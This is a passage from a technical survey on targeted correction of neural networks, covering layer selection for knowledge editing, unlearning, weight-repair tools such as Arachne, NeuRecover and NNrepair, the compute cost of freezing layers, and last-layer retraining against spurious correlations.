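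Gradients have worked better for choosing where to insert a new fact. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) looked for a "golden layer", a single layer where editing all the facts in a dataset works nearly as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. They then proposed Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA) to find such a layer without trying any edits. They also developed the weight-adjusted gradients described earlier.

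LGA needs a proxy set, which is a small sample of edits similar to the ones the engineer wants to make. For each question i in the proxy set, it computes the gradient of the loss on the question with the model's old answer, and again with the new one. The score for layer L is

score(L) = Σᵢ gᵢ,L(old) · gᵢ,L(new)

where the dot multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Suppose a layer's gradients are (3, 0) for the old answer and (0, 3) for the new one, while another layer's are (1, 1) for both. The first layer has the larger gradients, but its score is 0 and the second layer's is 2.

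LGA discards outlier scores and then selects the layer with the highest remaining score, so it can reject the layer that scored highest overall. Datta and colleagues used a stricter outlier threshold for some tasks than for others, so an engineer has one more setting to choose.

The tests compared LGA with causal tracing and with SaLEM, an earlier method that uses only the gradient for the new answer, on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. The table shows the accuracy of edits made with a version of ROME on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. The first two rows come from trying edits in every layer.

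| Choice of layer | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each sample | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| Best single layer | 0.826 | 0.991 | 0.854 |
| LGA | 0.748 | 0.956 | 0.812 |
| SaLEM | 0.406 | 0.840 | 0.815 |
| Causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.882 | 0.682 |

For GPT-2 XL, using one fixed layer scores about 0.06 lower than choosing the best layer for each sample. The layer LGA picks scores another 0.08 lower, but still does better than the one causal tracing picks. A fixed layer works less well on WikiBio than on the other four datasets, where the best single layer usually scored within about 0.02 of the best layer for each sample.

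LGA also scored higher overall than causal tracing in most of the other tests. The overall score averages accuracy with measures such as how well the model keeps unrelated facts. One exception was LLaMA2-7B on WikiRecent, a dataset of recent facts, where causal tracing was barely ahead (0.7456 against 0.7445). On the same dataset, SaLEM beat LGA on GPT-2 XL (0.707 against 0.700).

A comparison on ZSRE, a set of factual questions, helps reconcile these results with those of Hase and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, the overall score was 0.725 for random layers, 0.767 for causal tracing and 0.785 for LGA. Causal tracing achieved about 70% of LGA's improvement over random layers, although the random score averages only three layers per model. Tracing can apparently find a reasonable layer for a whole dataset, even though it doesn't predict which layer is best for each fact.

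LGA's main advantage over trying every layer is speed: it was about 30 to 60 times as fast on GPT-2 XL. But trying every layer on a proxy set of about 30 WikiBio samples found the best single layer for that model, with an accuracy of 0.826 against LGA's 0.748. An engineer who can test edits to every layer on a small sample would do better to do that than to use LGA.

Datta and colleagues justify the score mathematically. To reduce the loss on the new answer by a small amount δ, the shortest change to a layer has length δ / ‖g(new)‖. A high score guarantees that g(new) isn't too small, so a short change is enough. This argument doesn't explain why the old answer's gradient should help. If only the length of the change mattered, ranking layers by the length of g(new) alone would work best. But on WikiBio, that ranking chose a much worse layer than LGA did for GPT-2 XL, and the same layer for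 the other two models.

The sign of the score is also puzzling. When the dot product is positive, a small step that makes the new answer more likely also makes the old answer more likely, whereas an edit should make the old answer less likely. LGA therefore works in experiments, but there is still no good explanation for why.

A high LGA score also doesn't show where an error came from. Three of the five datasets mainly test whether a method can insert false facts, and when the model was right beforehand, there is no original error to trace. The best layers also depended mostly on the model rather than the dataset. When Datta and colleagues selected a layer using proxy sets from other datasets, accuracy differed by only 0.018 on average from selecting it with the matching dataset. The score predicts where a particular editing method will work in a particular model, which is useful to know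 before making an edit, but the prediction would be much the same whatever had caused the mistake.

### Removing memorised data

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget particular data, such as someone's phone number, without retraining it from scratch. The choice of layer could matter more for unlearning than for editing, because an edit only has to change the model's answer, while unlearning should remove the information so that nobody can recover it. Overriding a fact from a layer other than the one that stores it might hide the fact without erasing it.

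Many unlearning methods first look for the parameters that store the data to be forgotten, then change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind these methods in controlled experiments and concluded that it does not hold.

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in either the main weights of Qwen2.5-7B or an added LoRA adapter. Their score for locating the facts ranked the true location higher 98% of the time. They then tried to make the model forget 36 facts by changing either the main weights or an adapter. Changing the place where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36, which is about chance, while changing the adapter worked better for 35. Always changing the adapter would therefore have worked far better than choosing by location, even with every location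 known. But adapters and main weights are different kinds of parameters, so the result may not apply to a choice between layers.

Qian and colleagues propose choosing parameters by the predicted effect of the update instead. For each group of parameters, they use gradients to estimate how much the planned update would help the model forget (F), damage data it should keep (R), damage other protected behaviour (P) and change its output on neutral text (N). The score is

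(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group with F = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and N = 1 scores about 1, while one with F = 3, R = 0.5, P = 0 and N = 1 scores about 2.5. The second group is the better choice even though the first would help the model forget more.

This score depends on the training objective as well as the data. When Qian and colleagues calculated it for two common unlearning objectives, only about a quarter of the selected parameters were the same. A map of where the model stores a fact could not show this difference, because the fact's location does not depend on the objective.

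In tests on two models, the full method, which can revise its selection of parameters during training, beat ten alternatives in 19 of 20 comparisons. But it beat randomly chosen parameters by only 0.005 for one objective and 0.007 for the other, on a score that measures forgetting minus damage. Random choice did better than seven of the nine remaining methods, including the published methods WAGLE and MemFlex. Those methods seem to have selected parameters that were worse than average to change.

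Other results favour localisation. In tests of removing hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, *CLUE* (2025) reports that methods that first locate the parameters to change preserved a model's other abilities much better than methods that fine-tune the model. The paper attributes this to protecting the neurons that other tasks need. Changing fewer weights could also preserve those abilities, wherever the weights are, so a fair test would include changing an equally small random selection.

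The best evidence that location matters comes from *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two language models on the personal details of invented people, split into groups. Training on each group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, assigned to that group, so the researchers could check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that stored the details. The best of three leading methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515 on this test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still made the smaller model forget email addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the correct weights.

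The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the email addresses by briefly training the model on other people's data and prompting it repeatedly. They recovered the fewest addresses after using the method that was given the correct weights, which suggests that this method had erased more of them instead of only suppressing them. But for phone numbers and driving licence numbers, SimNPO protected against recovery equally well.

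The experiment's conditions suited precise unlearning because the details to forget and the details to keep were in separate weights. Ordinary training doesn't separate them, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a normal model may spread a memory across many weights. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, so that nobody has to find it afterwards.

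## Computing a correction for a few weights

After choosing which weights to change, an engineer has to find new values for them. Gradient descent and rank-one editing are two ways to do this. Software engineering researchers have developed others, modelled on automated program repair, in which a tool finds suspicious lines of code and tries replacements until the failing tests pass. For a neural network, the failing tests are misclassified inputs and the passing tests are inputs the network classifies correctly. Repair tools for neural networks often change only a handful of weights.

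### Searching for better values

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a tool called Arachne, which at first changed only weights in the last layer. It scores each weight in two ways. One is the gradient of the loss on the failing inputs. The other is the weight's forward impact, which is its value multiplied by the activation that enters it, or in other words its contribution to a class's score. A weight can have a large impact without having much to do with the error, so Arachne keeps the two scores separate:

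1. Rank the weights by gradient and keep the highest, 20 for each failing input.
2. Compute the forward impact of the weights that remain.
3. Discard any weight that another weight beats on both scores.

The weights left after step 3 form a Pareto front. In this invented example, the network gives a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for deer. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three class scores are therefore −0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Each weight's gradient is the derivative for its class score multiplied by the activation that enters the weight, and is shown here without its sign.

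| Weight | Class it feeds | Activation | Value | Gradient | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.0 |
| B | dog | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| C | dog | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| D | deer | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |

Suppose step 1 keeps three weights, A, B and C, and drops D because it has the smallest gradient, even though it has the largest forward impact. C has a smaller gradient and a smaller impact than A, so Arachne drops it too. A has a larger gradient than B but a smaller impact, so Arachne keeps both and searches for new values for them. Rescaling the layers can still change the selection, because it changes the gradients but not the forward impacts.

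Arachne finds the new values by particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 "particles" is a complete list of candidate values for the selected weights, drawn at random from a distribution that matches the layer's existing weights. At every step, each particle keeps some of its previous motion and also moves towards two points: the best values on its own path so far and the best values in the whole swarm. To score a particle, Arachne puts its values into the network, runs the failing inputs and 200 correct ones, and computes

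(errors fixed + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (inputs still correct + 1) / (loss on correct inputs + 1)

Gradient descent can't use a count of errors directly because a very small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, so its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. A search can use the count, but searching takes a lot of computation when there are many weights, which is the main reason for selecting so few. The 2026 Shapley-guided method mentioned earlier also computes its repair without gradients.

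Sohn and colleagues first tried to fix one misclassified image at a time in networks that they had deliberately under-trained. In 30 attempts per dataset, Arachne succeeded 20% of the time on Fashion-MNIST, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on a set of German traffic signs. Choosing weights by gradient alone fixed the image less often on CIFAR-10 (23%) and the traffic signs (33%), and choosing them at random never worked. This comparison was unfair to the alternatives because they could change only as many weights as there were failing images, in this case one, while Arachne could select several.

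They also compared Arachne with fine-tuning on the same inputs, which they call retraining. Each repair used five examples of the network's most common mistake, such as cats labelled as dogs. The table gives the average results on test images.

| Dataset | Method | Errors fixed | New errors | Net errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | +8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 549.0 | 452.0 | +97.0 |
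| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | −21.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fine-tuning | 140.8 | 122.1 | +18.7 |

Arachne disturbed far fewer images, an advantage that Sohn and colleagues emphasise. But fine-tuning had the better net result on both datasets and corrected more of the cats that the repair was meant to help (200.1 against Arachne's 89.8). The test favoured fine-tuning, because an under-trained network benefits from almost any extra training and because Sohn and colleagues used test accuracy to decide when to stop training.

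### Arachne's selection against random weights

A revised version of the paper, *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), extends the selection to other layers and divides each score on the failing inputs by one plus the same score on an equal number of inputs the network gets right. It also replaces the particle swarm with differential evolution, which makes a new candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two existing candidates to a third.

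To test how well Arachne selects faulty weights, Sohn and colleagues added noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test results changed. On Fashion-MNIST, the damaged weight ranked above a randomly chosen undamaged one with probability 0.9945 using Arachne's scores and 0.9237 using gradients alone. That network has about 79,400 weights, so even at 0.9945, about 440 undamaged weights rank above the damaged one on average, whereas Arachne typically changes only about eight. Sohn and colleagues also chose the damaged weight from those with above-average gradients, which makes it easier to find with a gradient score.

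The more useful test involved ordinary errors. In each of 30 runs per dataset, Arachne tried to fix a random tenth of a network's test errors, using weights selected in three ways. This time, the three selections had about the same number of weights.

| Dataset | Selection | Targeted errors fixed | Correct inputs broken | Net change in correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
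| CIFAR-10 | Gradient only | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient only | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient only | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

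Arachne's selection fixed more of the targeted errors than a random selection on every dataset, so its scores can be used to find weights that affect the network's answers. But random selection gave a better net result on two of the three datasets, and on those two, leaving the network alone would have been better than repairing it. Selecting weights by gradient alone gave the worst net result on all three. Sohn and colleagues suggest that a weight with a large gradient can have little forward impact, so the search has to change it a lot, which disturbs the network's answers on other inputs.

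Arachne does better when all the targeted errors are of one kind. On CIFAR-10, it fixed 83% of the cats misclassified as dogs that it used for the repair, and 71% of those in a held-out half of the test set, so the repair generalised beyond the images used for it. However, with the same settings, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points while accuracy on dogs fell by 37. Arachne had mostly moved the boundary between the two classes. An engineer could probably make a similar trade by adding a constant to the score for "cat", without selecting any weights. When Sohn and colleagues gave the failing images a tenth of the importance in the search, accuracy on cats rose by 5.7 points and accuracy on dogs fell by 3.8.

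Such a trade can still be worthwhile if one mistake is much more serious than the other. Sohn and colleagues give the example of a network reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### Using the training history to avoid new errors

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, blamed Arachne's new errors on its original selection method, which looked only at failing inputs. Their tool compares the network after its last epoch of training with a copy saved one epoch earlier. Some inputs have regressed, meaning that the earlier copy got them right and the final network gets them wrong. Others have improved. The tool then selects

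(B_reg ∩ F_reg ∩ W_diff) \ (B_imp ∩ F_imp)

B_reg contains the weights with the largest gradients on regressed inputs, F_reg contains those with the largest forward impacts on the same inputs, and B_imp and F_imp are the corresponding sets for improved inputs. W_diff contains the weights that moved most during the last epoch. If weights 1, 2 and 3 are in both B_reg and F_reg, weights 2, 3 and 4 moved most, and weight 3 is in both B_imp and F_imp, only weight 2 qualifies. The reasoning is that an input the network recently got right should be easy to recover, and that weights behind recent improvements are risky to change. NeuRecover considers only fully connected layers and, like the first version of Arachne, uses a particle swarm.

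Tokui and colleagues tested parts of this rule on nine combinations of network and dataset. Protecting the weights behind improvements gave better accuracy in seven. Requiring a weight to have changed in the last epoch helped in only five. They compared these variants with each other but not with random weights.

A change to the search's scoring formula made a much larger difference. Arachne's formula adds up raw counts, so the result depends strongly on how many failing and correct inputs the engineer includes. NeuRecover uses the share of each group instead. With the same method of selecting weights, this change reduced the share of correct images that the repair broke from 18.7% to 4.1% for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10. NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne may therefore come more from how it scores candidate values than from how it chooses weights.

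Tokui and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison with retraining by training new networks from scratch with the failing inputs added to the training data. Full retraining gave higher accuracy in all nine combinations. NeuRecover broke fewer previously correct inputs in six, but it lowered the original network's accuracy in seven.

NeuRecover's main strength is that it introduces few new errors when fixing one kind of error. The next table shows attempts to stop the same VGG16 network from labelling cats as dogs. New errors are given as a share of the images that the network originally classified correctly.

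| Method | Targeted errors fixed | New errors | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.33 points |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.00 points |
| Full retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.23 points |

NeuRecover caused only about 40 new errors in 10,000 test images, compared with about 400 for full retraining, but it also fixed few of the errors it targeted. Accuracy rose by 0.33 points, or 33 images, so it must have fixed about 73 errors in all, only about 16 of them the targeted kind. Tokui and colleagues argue that such conservative repair suits safety-critical systems, where engineers have to investigate each new failure even if overall accuracy improves.

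### An industrial trial

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to repair a network at Fujitsu without causing new errors. The network sorted photographs of cars into seven classes, and the dataset had 10,186 images. Nobody had saved copies of the network during training, so they used a simplified tool, NeuRecoverLite. It selects weights that have both large gradients and large forward impacts on inputs the network gets wrong, but excludes those that also have both on inputs it gets right. Half of the particles in its search start from the network's original weights, which makes a harmful change less likely.

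They tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each one ten times. For cars seen from the front or back, some settings repaired errors without causing new ones on images of that kind. For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid new errors. When they allowed no new errors on either the training or the test data, the number of repairs fell to "0 or 1". Some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Because they looked for the settings with the fewest new errors on the test data, results on new images will probably be somewhat worse.

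Counterintuitively, checking candidates against 1,000 correct images instead of 500 led to more new errors. Nakagawa and colleagues point out that the scoring formula uses the share of images that stay correct, so doubling the sample halves the penalty for each new error, from 0.012 to 0.006 in their settings. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sample twice as large should also contain about twice as many of the new errors.

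### Solving for the new values

A search may miss a good set of values even when one exists. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) instead finds the weights with a constraint solver. It adds an unknown change δ to a few weights in one layer and turns each failing and correct input into an inequality that the repaired layer must satisfy.

At the last layer, the requirement is that the correct class get the highest score. An inner layer has no label, so NNrepair uses an activation pattern, a list of neurons that should be on or off. It finds the pattern by running many images through the network and looking for combinations of on and off neurons that nearly always accompany a correct answer for a given class. The suspicious neurons are those whose state on a failing input differs from the pattern.

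To choose among the weights that feed a suspicious neuron, NNrepair uses forward impact without gradients. It averages the size of each weight's contribution over the failing inputs and subtracts the average over correct ones. In the paper's example, a neuron should be off for class 0 but is on for one failing input. The two activations entering it are 2.5 and 2.75, with weights of 2 and −1.5, so it receives 0.875. NNrepair changes the second weight, which gives the constraint

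2 × 2.5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75 ≤ 0

Any δ of about −0.32 or below satisfies this. Usman and colleagues use −0.4, which corrects the failing input and keeps the four other inputs they list correct.

The paper then gives another input, (0.6, 1), which the repaired network misclassifies, and corrects the error by raising one last-layer weight from 1.5 to 1.6. The paper's numbers imply that the original network classified this input correctly, with scores of about 5.1 for class 0 and 6.9 for class 1. The first repair changed those scores to about 5.9 and 5.6, which caused the error. A δ of −0.32 would have met every constraint and avoided this, but none of the listed inputs favored that value over the one the solver chose.

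For a real classifier, NNrepair computes a separate repair for each class and then combines the results. The table below shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points. The poisoned networks contain a backdoor, and the adversarial images have small alterations designed to cause mistakes.

| Network and target | Layer changed | Accuracy on target images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
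| MNIST, poisoned | Inner | +1.81 | −0.01 |
| MNIST, poisoned | Last | +45.56 | −3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | Inner | +0.81 | +0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned | Last | +3.77 | −0.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial | Inner | +3.87 | −4.15 |
| MNIST, adversarial | Last | +10.40 | −3.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Inner | +0.34 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Last | +0.27 | −0.27 |

At best, NNrepair raised accuracy on poisoned digits from 10.38% to 55.94%, so the backdoor still worked on many images. The best gain on ordinary errors was 0.20 points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Usman and colleagues tried several ways of combining the repairs and report the one with the best test result. NNrepair requires only knowledge of which answers are wrong, whereas the rank-one edits described earlier require a copy of an image without the trigger.

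Neither depth was best in every case, and Usman and colleagues conclude that different failures may need repairs at different layers. They don't compare their selection of weights with a random selection. They do compare NNrepair with MODE, a method that retrains on specially chosen inputs. MODE did better on the weaker of two MNIST networks (+0.37 points against +0.20) and worse on the stronger one (−0.40 against +0.02). They acknowledge that NNrepair still needs a fuller comparison with fine-tuning and retraining.

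### What a provable repair guarantees

Provable repair methods guarantee the right answer on every listed input. Changing only one layer makes this practical. If the earlier layers are frozen, the activations entering the changed layer are fixed for each input, so the layer's outputs are linear in the unknown changes. At the last layer, a requirement such as "the score for cat must exceed the score for dog" is therefore a linear inequality. An ordinary linear programming solver can find the smallest changes that satisfy thousands of these inequalities, or show that none exist.

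If two layers can change, their unknown corrections multiply each other. In the two-layer network from the start, with weights of 1 and 3 and a target of 6, changing only the second weight by b gives 3 + b = 6. Changing the first weight by a as well gives (1 + a)(3 + b) = 6, which contains the product ab. With many weights and inputs, equations with such products are far harder to solve than linear ones.

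Changing a single inner layer is also difficult, because the ReLUs after it may switch on or off as its weights change. Each combination of on and off states gives a different linear problem, and 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Fixing the states in advance leaves only one linear problem but may rule out good repairs. NNrepair avoids calculating how the change affects later layers by aiming for an activation pattern that tends to accompany the correct label in the data. Its inner-layer repairs therefore guarantee the pattern but not the label.

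Even at the last layer, NNrepair can lose a guarantee when it merges its repairs. The repair for cats ensures that the cat score is highest on the listed cat images, assuming the other scores stay the same. But the repair for dogs may raise the dog score on those images.

The guarantee also does little to show whether the engineer chose the right layer. The last layer of ResNet-18 receives 512 activations. If the activation vectors of up to 512 listed images are linearly independent, suitable weights exist for any labels, even random ones. Solving the constraints for a short list of failures is therefore no evidence that the layer was at fault, and it doesn't guarantee that the correction will fix held-out failures or avoid new errors.

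Some guarantees need to cover a whole region of inputs, such as every position of an approaching aircraft within a certain range, and a region can contain infinitely many inputs, so they can't all be listed. One approach is to repair the network for a short list of inputs, search for another input that still breaks the rule, add it to the list and repeat. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) applies this counterexample-guided approach to safety repair. The approach requires a precise rule to check against, and Usman and colleagues note that image classification has no such formal specification. They also tried to extend an earlier constraint-based method to images and found this difficult. The earlier method had handled a two-dimensional slice of the inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

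### Changing the structure of a block

*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changes much more of the network. It selects a whole block of layers and alters both the block's weights and the operations it performs.

The selection starts from a measure used to find faulty lines in ordinary programs. If a neuron is active on a share m of the misclassified inputs and a share c of the correct ones, its suspiciousness is

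s = m / (m + c)

A neuron that is active on 80% of errors and 20% of correct inputs scores 0.8, while one that is equally active on both scores 0.5. ArchRepair multiplies this score by the distance between the neuron's gradient and the average gradient, then picks the block with the most high-scoring neurons. The multiplier is meant to give less weight to neurons with small gradients, but it doesn't always do so. If the average is 5, a neuron with a gradient of 0 gets the same multiplier as one with a gradient of 10.

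ArchRepair lets each layer in the selected block take input from any earlier one through a weighted mixture of six operations, including pooling, different kinds of convolution, and no connection. It alternates between training the mixture and training the weights, keeps the operation with the largest share at each connection, and then fine-tunes the block.

Qi and colleagues tested the selection by repairing each of four blocks separately. The table shows the resulting accuracy, with the selected block in bold.

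| Network and dataset | Original | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 85.37% | 86.38% | 85.09% | **88.29%** |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.17% | 82.12% | 84.31% | **89.58%** | 87.25% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 45.15% | 46.11% | 46.29% | 47.13% | **47.35%** |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.27% | 45.83% | 46.55% | **47.82%** | 46.27% |

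ArchRepair selected the best block in all four cases. Random choices would do this one time in 256. However, ArchRepair picked the same block for both datasets in each network, so the results may amount to only two independent successes, which chance would produce one time in 16. Using a fixed block for each architecture would also have done just as well. Pasichnyk's later test of every combination in ResNet-18 was similar but had the opposite result. It started from a more accurate network and changed only weights.

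Most of ArchRepair's gains seem to come from the change in structure or the longer training that came with it. In a preliminary experiment, Qi and colleagues used gradients from 100 failures to choose a block and tuned only its weights. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.19 points and ResNet-50's by 0.07. Tuning all of ResNet-18 raised its accuracy by 0.73 points but took nearly twice as long. Across three networks and two datasets, tuning the whole network was more accurate than tuning the block in five of six cases.

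ArchRepair's full version also did better on CIFAR-10 than six other repair methods, including Arachne and three that tune the whole network. The results give overall accuracy, so they don't show how many images the network classified correctly before the repair but misclassified after it.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Qi and colleagues used 1,000 test errors for the repair and removed them from the test set before measuring accuracy. They don't make clear whether the original accuracy of about 85% comes from the full test set or the reduced one. A network with 1,500 errors in 10,000 images has an accuracy of 85%, but removing 1,000 of those errors from the test set would raise it to 94.4% without any repair. The comparison between blocks doesn't have this problem, because they measured all four the same way.

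## Choosing between targeted correction and full retraining

An engineer who has a correction must still decide whether to use it or retrain the network from scratch. The two options differ in how much compute they use, how many errors they fix and introduce, how well they handle held-out failures, and whether the fixes survive later changes. Few papers measure all of this for both options. Compute is the easiest to estimate, and reported savings often have little to do with which layers the engineer chose.

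### What freezing layers saves

In each training step, the forward pass computes activations, and the backward pass computes activation gradients and weight gradients. Activation gradients carry the error from each layer to the one before it, while weight gradients determine how each layer changes. These three computations take about the same amount of work. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass for deep convolutional networks trained with large batches. For the first layer, the ratio is one to one because no earlier layer needs an activation gradient.

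Freezing a layer removes only its weight gradient. *SlimFit* (2023) gives an example with three layers. Without the biases, it is

y₁ = xW₁, y₂ = y₁W₂, y₃ = y₂W₃

If gₙ is the gradient at yₙ, the backward pass includes

g₂ = g₃W₃ᵀ, g₁ = g₂W₂ᵀ, ∂L/∂W₂ = y₁ᵀg₂

Freezing W₂ removes the need to compute y₁ᵀg₂ or keep y₁ in memory. But updating W₁ still requires g₁, so the error still has to pass back through W₂. As *SmartFRZ* (2024) explains, freezing a layer saves no computation in the forward pass, and it avoids computing activation gradients only when all the earlier layers are frozen too.

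The table applies this to a network of ten layers, where each part of a step costs one unit per layer.

| Layers trained | Forward pass | Activation gradients | Weight gradients | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 9 | 10 | 29 | – |
| Layer 1 only | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 31% |
| Layer 6 only | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 48% |
| Layer 10 only | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 62% |
| Layer 10 only, with stored inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 93% |

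Training only an early layer saves at most about a third of the computation in each training step. The saving is smaller in a transformer with a long input, because comparing every token with every other token uses no weights. In the resource-use formulas of *MISA* (2025), freezing a layer removes the weight-gradient terms but leaves the terms that grow with the square of the input's length.

Pasichnyk reports an 85% saving for ResNet-18 by comparing 30 epochs with 200, so the figure would be the same for any choice of layers. The three retrained groups include conv1, the first layer, so each step still needs the whole forward pass and nearly all the activation gradients. Based on the network's dimensions, freezing the other four groups removes about half of the weight-gradient work, or 17% of each step's computation. Including this reduction would raise the saving from 85% to about 88%.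 Compared with training every layer for 30 epochs, retraining only the three groups saves 17%.

Finding good layers also takes training time. Pasichnyk's full training run took 85 minutes on one GPU, so skipping 85% of it saves a little over an hour, but testing all 35 combinations took 1,050 epochs, more than five full training runs.

Another alternative to retraining for 200 epochs is to retrain for fewer. In Pasichnyk's tests, networks trained from scratch averaged 95.49% accuracy after 200 epochs, 94.98% after 100 and 94.55% after 60. Halving the number of epochs lowered accuracy by about half a point, a larger change than any of the 35 corrections produced. If a network already scores about 95.5%, a shorter retraining run on the same data would be worse than leaving it unchanged.

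Savings are much larger when all the trained layers are at the end of the network. The frozen layers then always give the same output for the same input, so the engineer can compute those outputs once and store them. *Egeria* (2022) does this to speed up ordinary training. For ResNet-50, its stored activations took up 1.5 to 5.3 times as much space as the input data. Compressing and decompressing them also takes time, which *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) includes in its measurements of training speed. Random cropping and flipping make storage harder because they change the input in every epoch.

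The inputs to the last layer are far smaller than the inputs to earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on 1.2 million images in minutes on one GPU, after a single pass to extract the features.

### Misleading correlations

Retraining the last layer works when a network has learned the right features but gives too much weight to the wrong ones. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, the dataset with misleading backgrounds. Their network's accuracy in the worst of the four groups (combinations of bird and background) was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, even though its answers often depended on the background.

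Deep feature reweighting discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table compares it with Group DRO, which trains the whole network and gives extra weight to the groups where the network does worst. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with mean accuracy in brackets. The last two datasets contain text.

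| Dataset | Original network | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

Retraining one layer did about as well as training the whole network, which makes this the strongest case for a targeted correction. It still introduced new errors, and mean accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Group DRO lowered mean accuracy by a similar amount, presumably because a network trained with either method stops using a shortcut that usually leads to the right answer.

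Balanced data seems to matter more than the choice of layer. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found no improvement from retraining the last layer on data with the same mix of groups as the original training data. With a more even mix, worst-group accuracy rose sharply. Before crediting the last layer for a similar gain, an engineer would need to train all the layers on the same balanced data for comparison.

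Higher accuracy on the worst-performing group can also hide losses in other groups. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. They pasted patches into some of the photographs to create malignant examples with patches.

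| Group | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| All images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Accuracy on malignant lesions without patches rose by 21 points, but benign lesions without patches then became the worst group, at 77.7%, so the lowest accuracy of any group rose by only 13 points. This trade-off may suit a cancer test, where missing a malignant lesion is the more serious mistake. The network still did much better on malignant lesions that had a patch, so the patches evidently still influenced it. It may have learned to recognise the pasting. Le and colleagues also found neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can change how much such a neuron counts, but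 it can't separate the two responses.

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces this mixing to average pooling, the step before the last layer in many convolutional networks. Pooling replaces each filter's responses across the image with their average. If a filter responds with 4 at the bird, 4 at the water and 0 at two other positions, the last layer receives only the average, 2, which doesn't show how much came from the bird.

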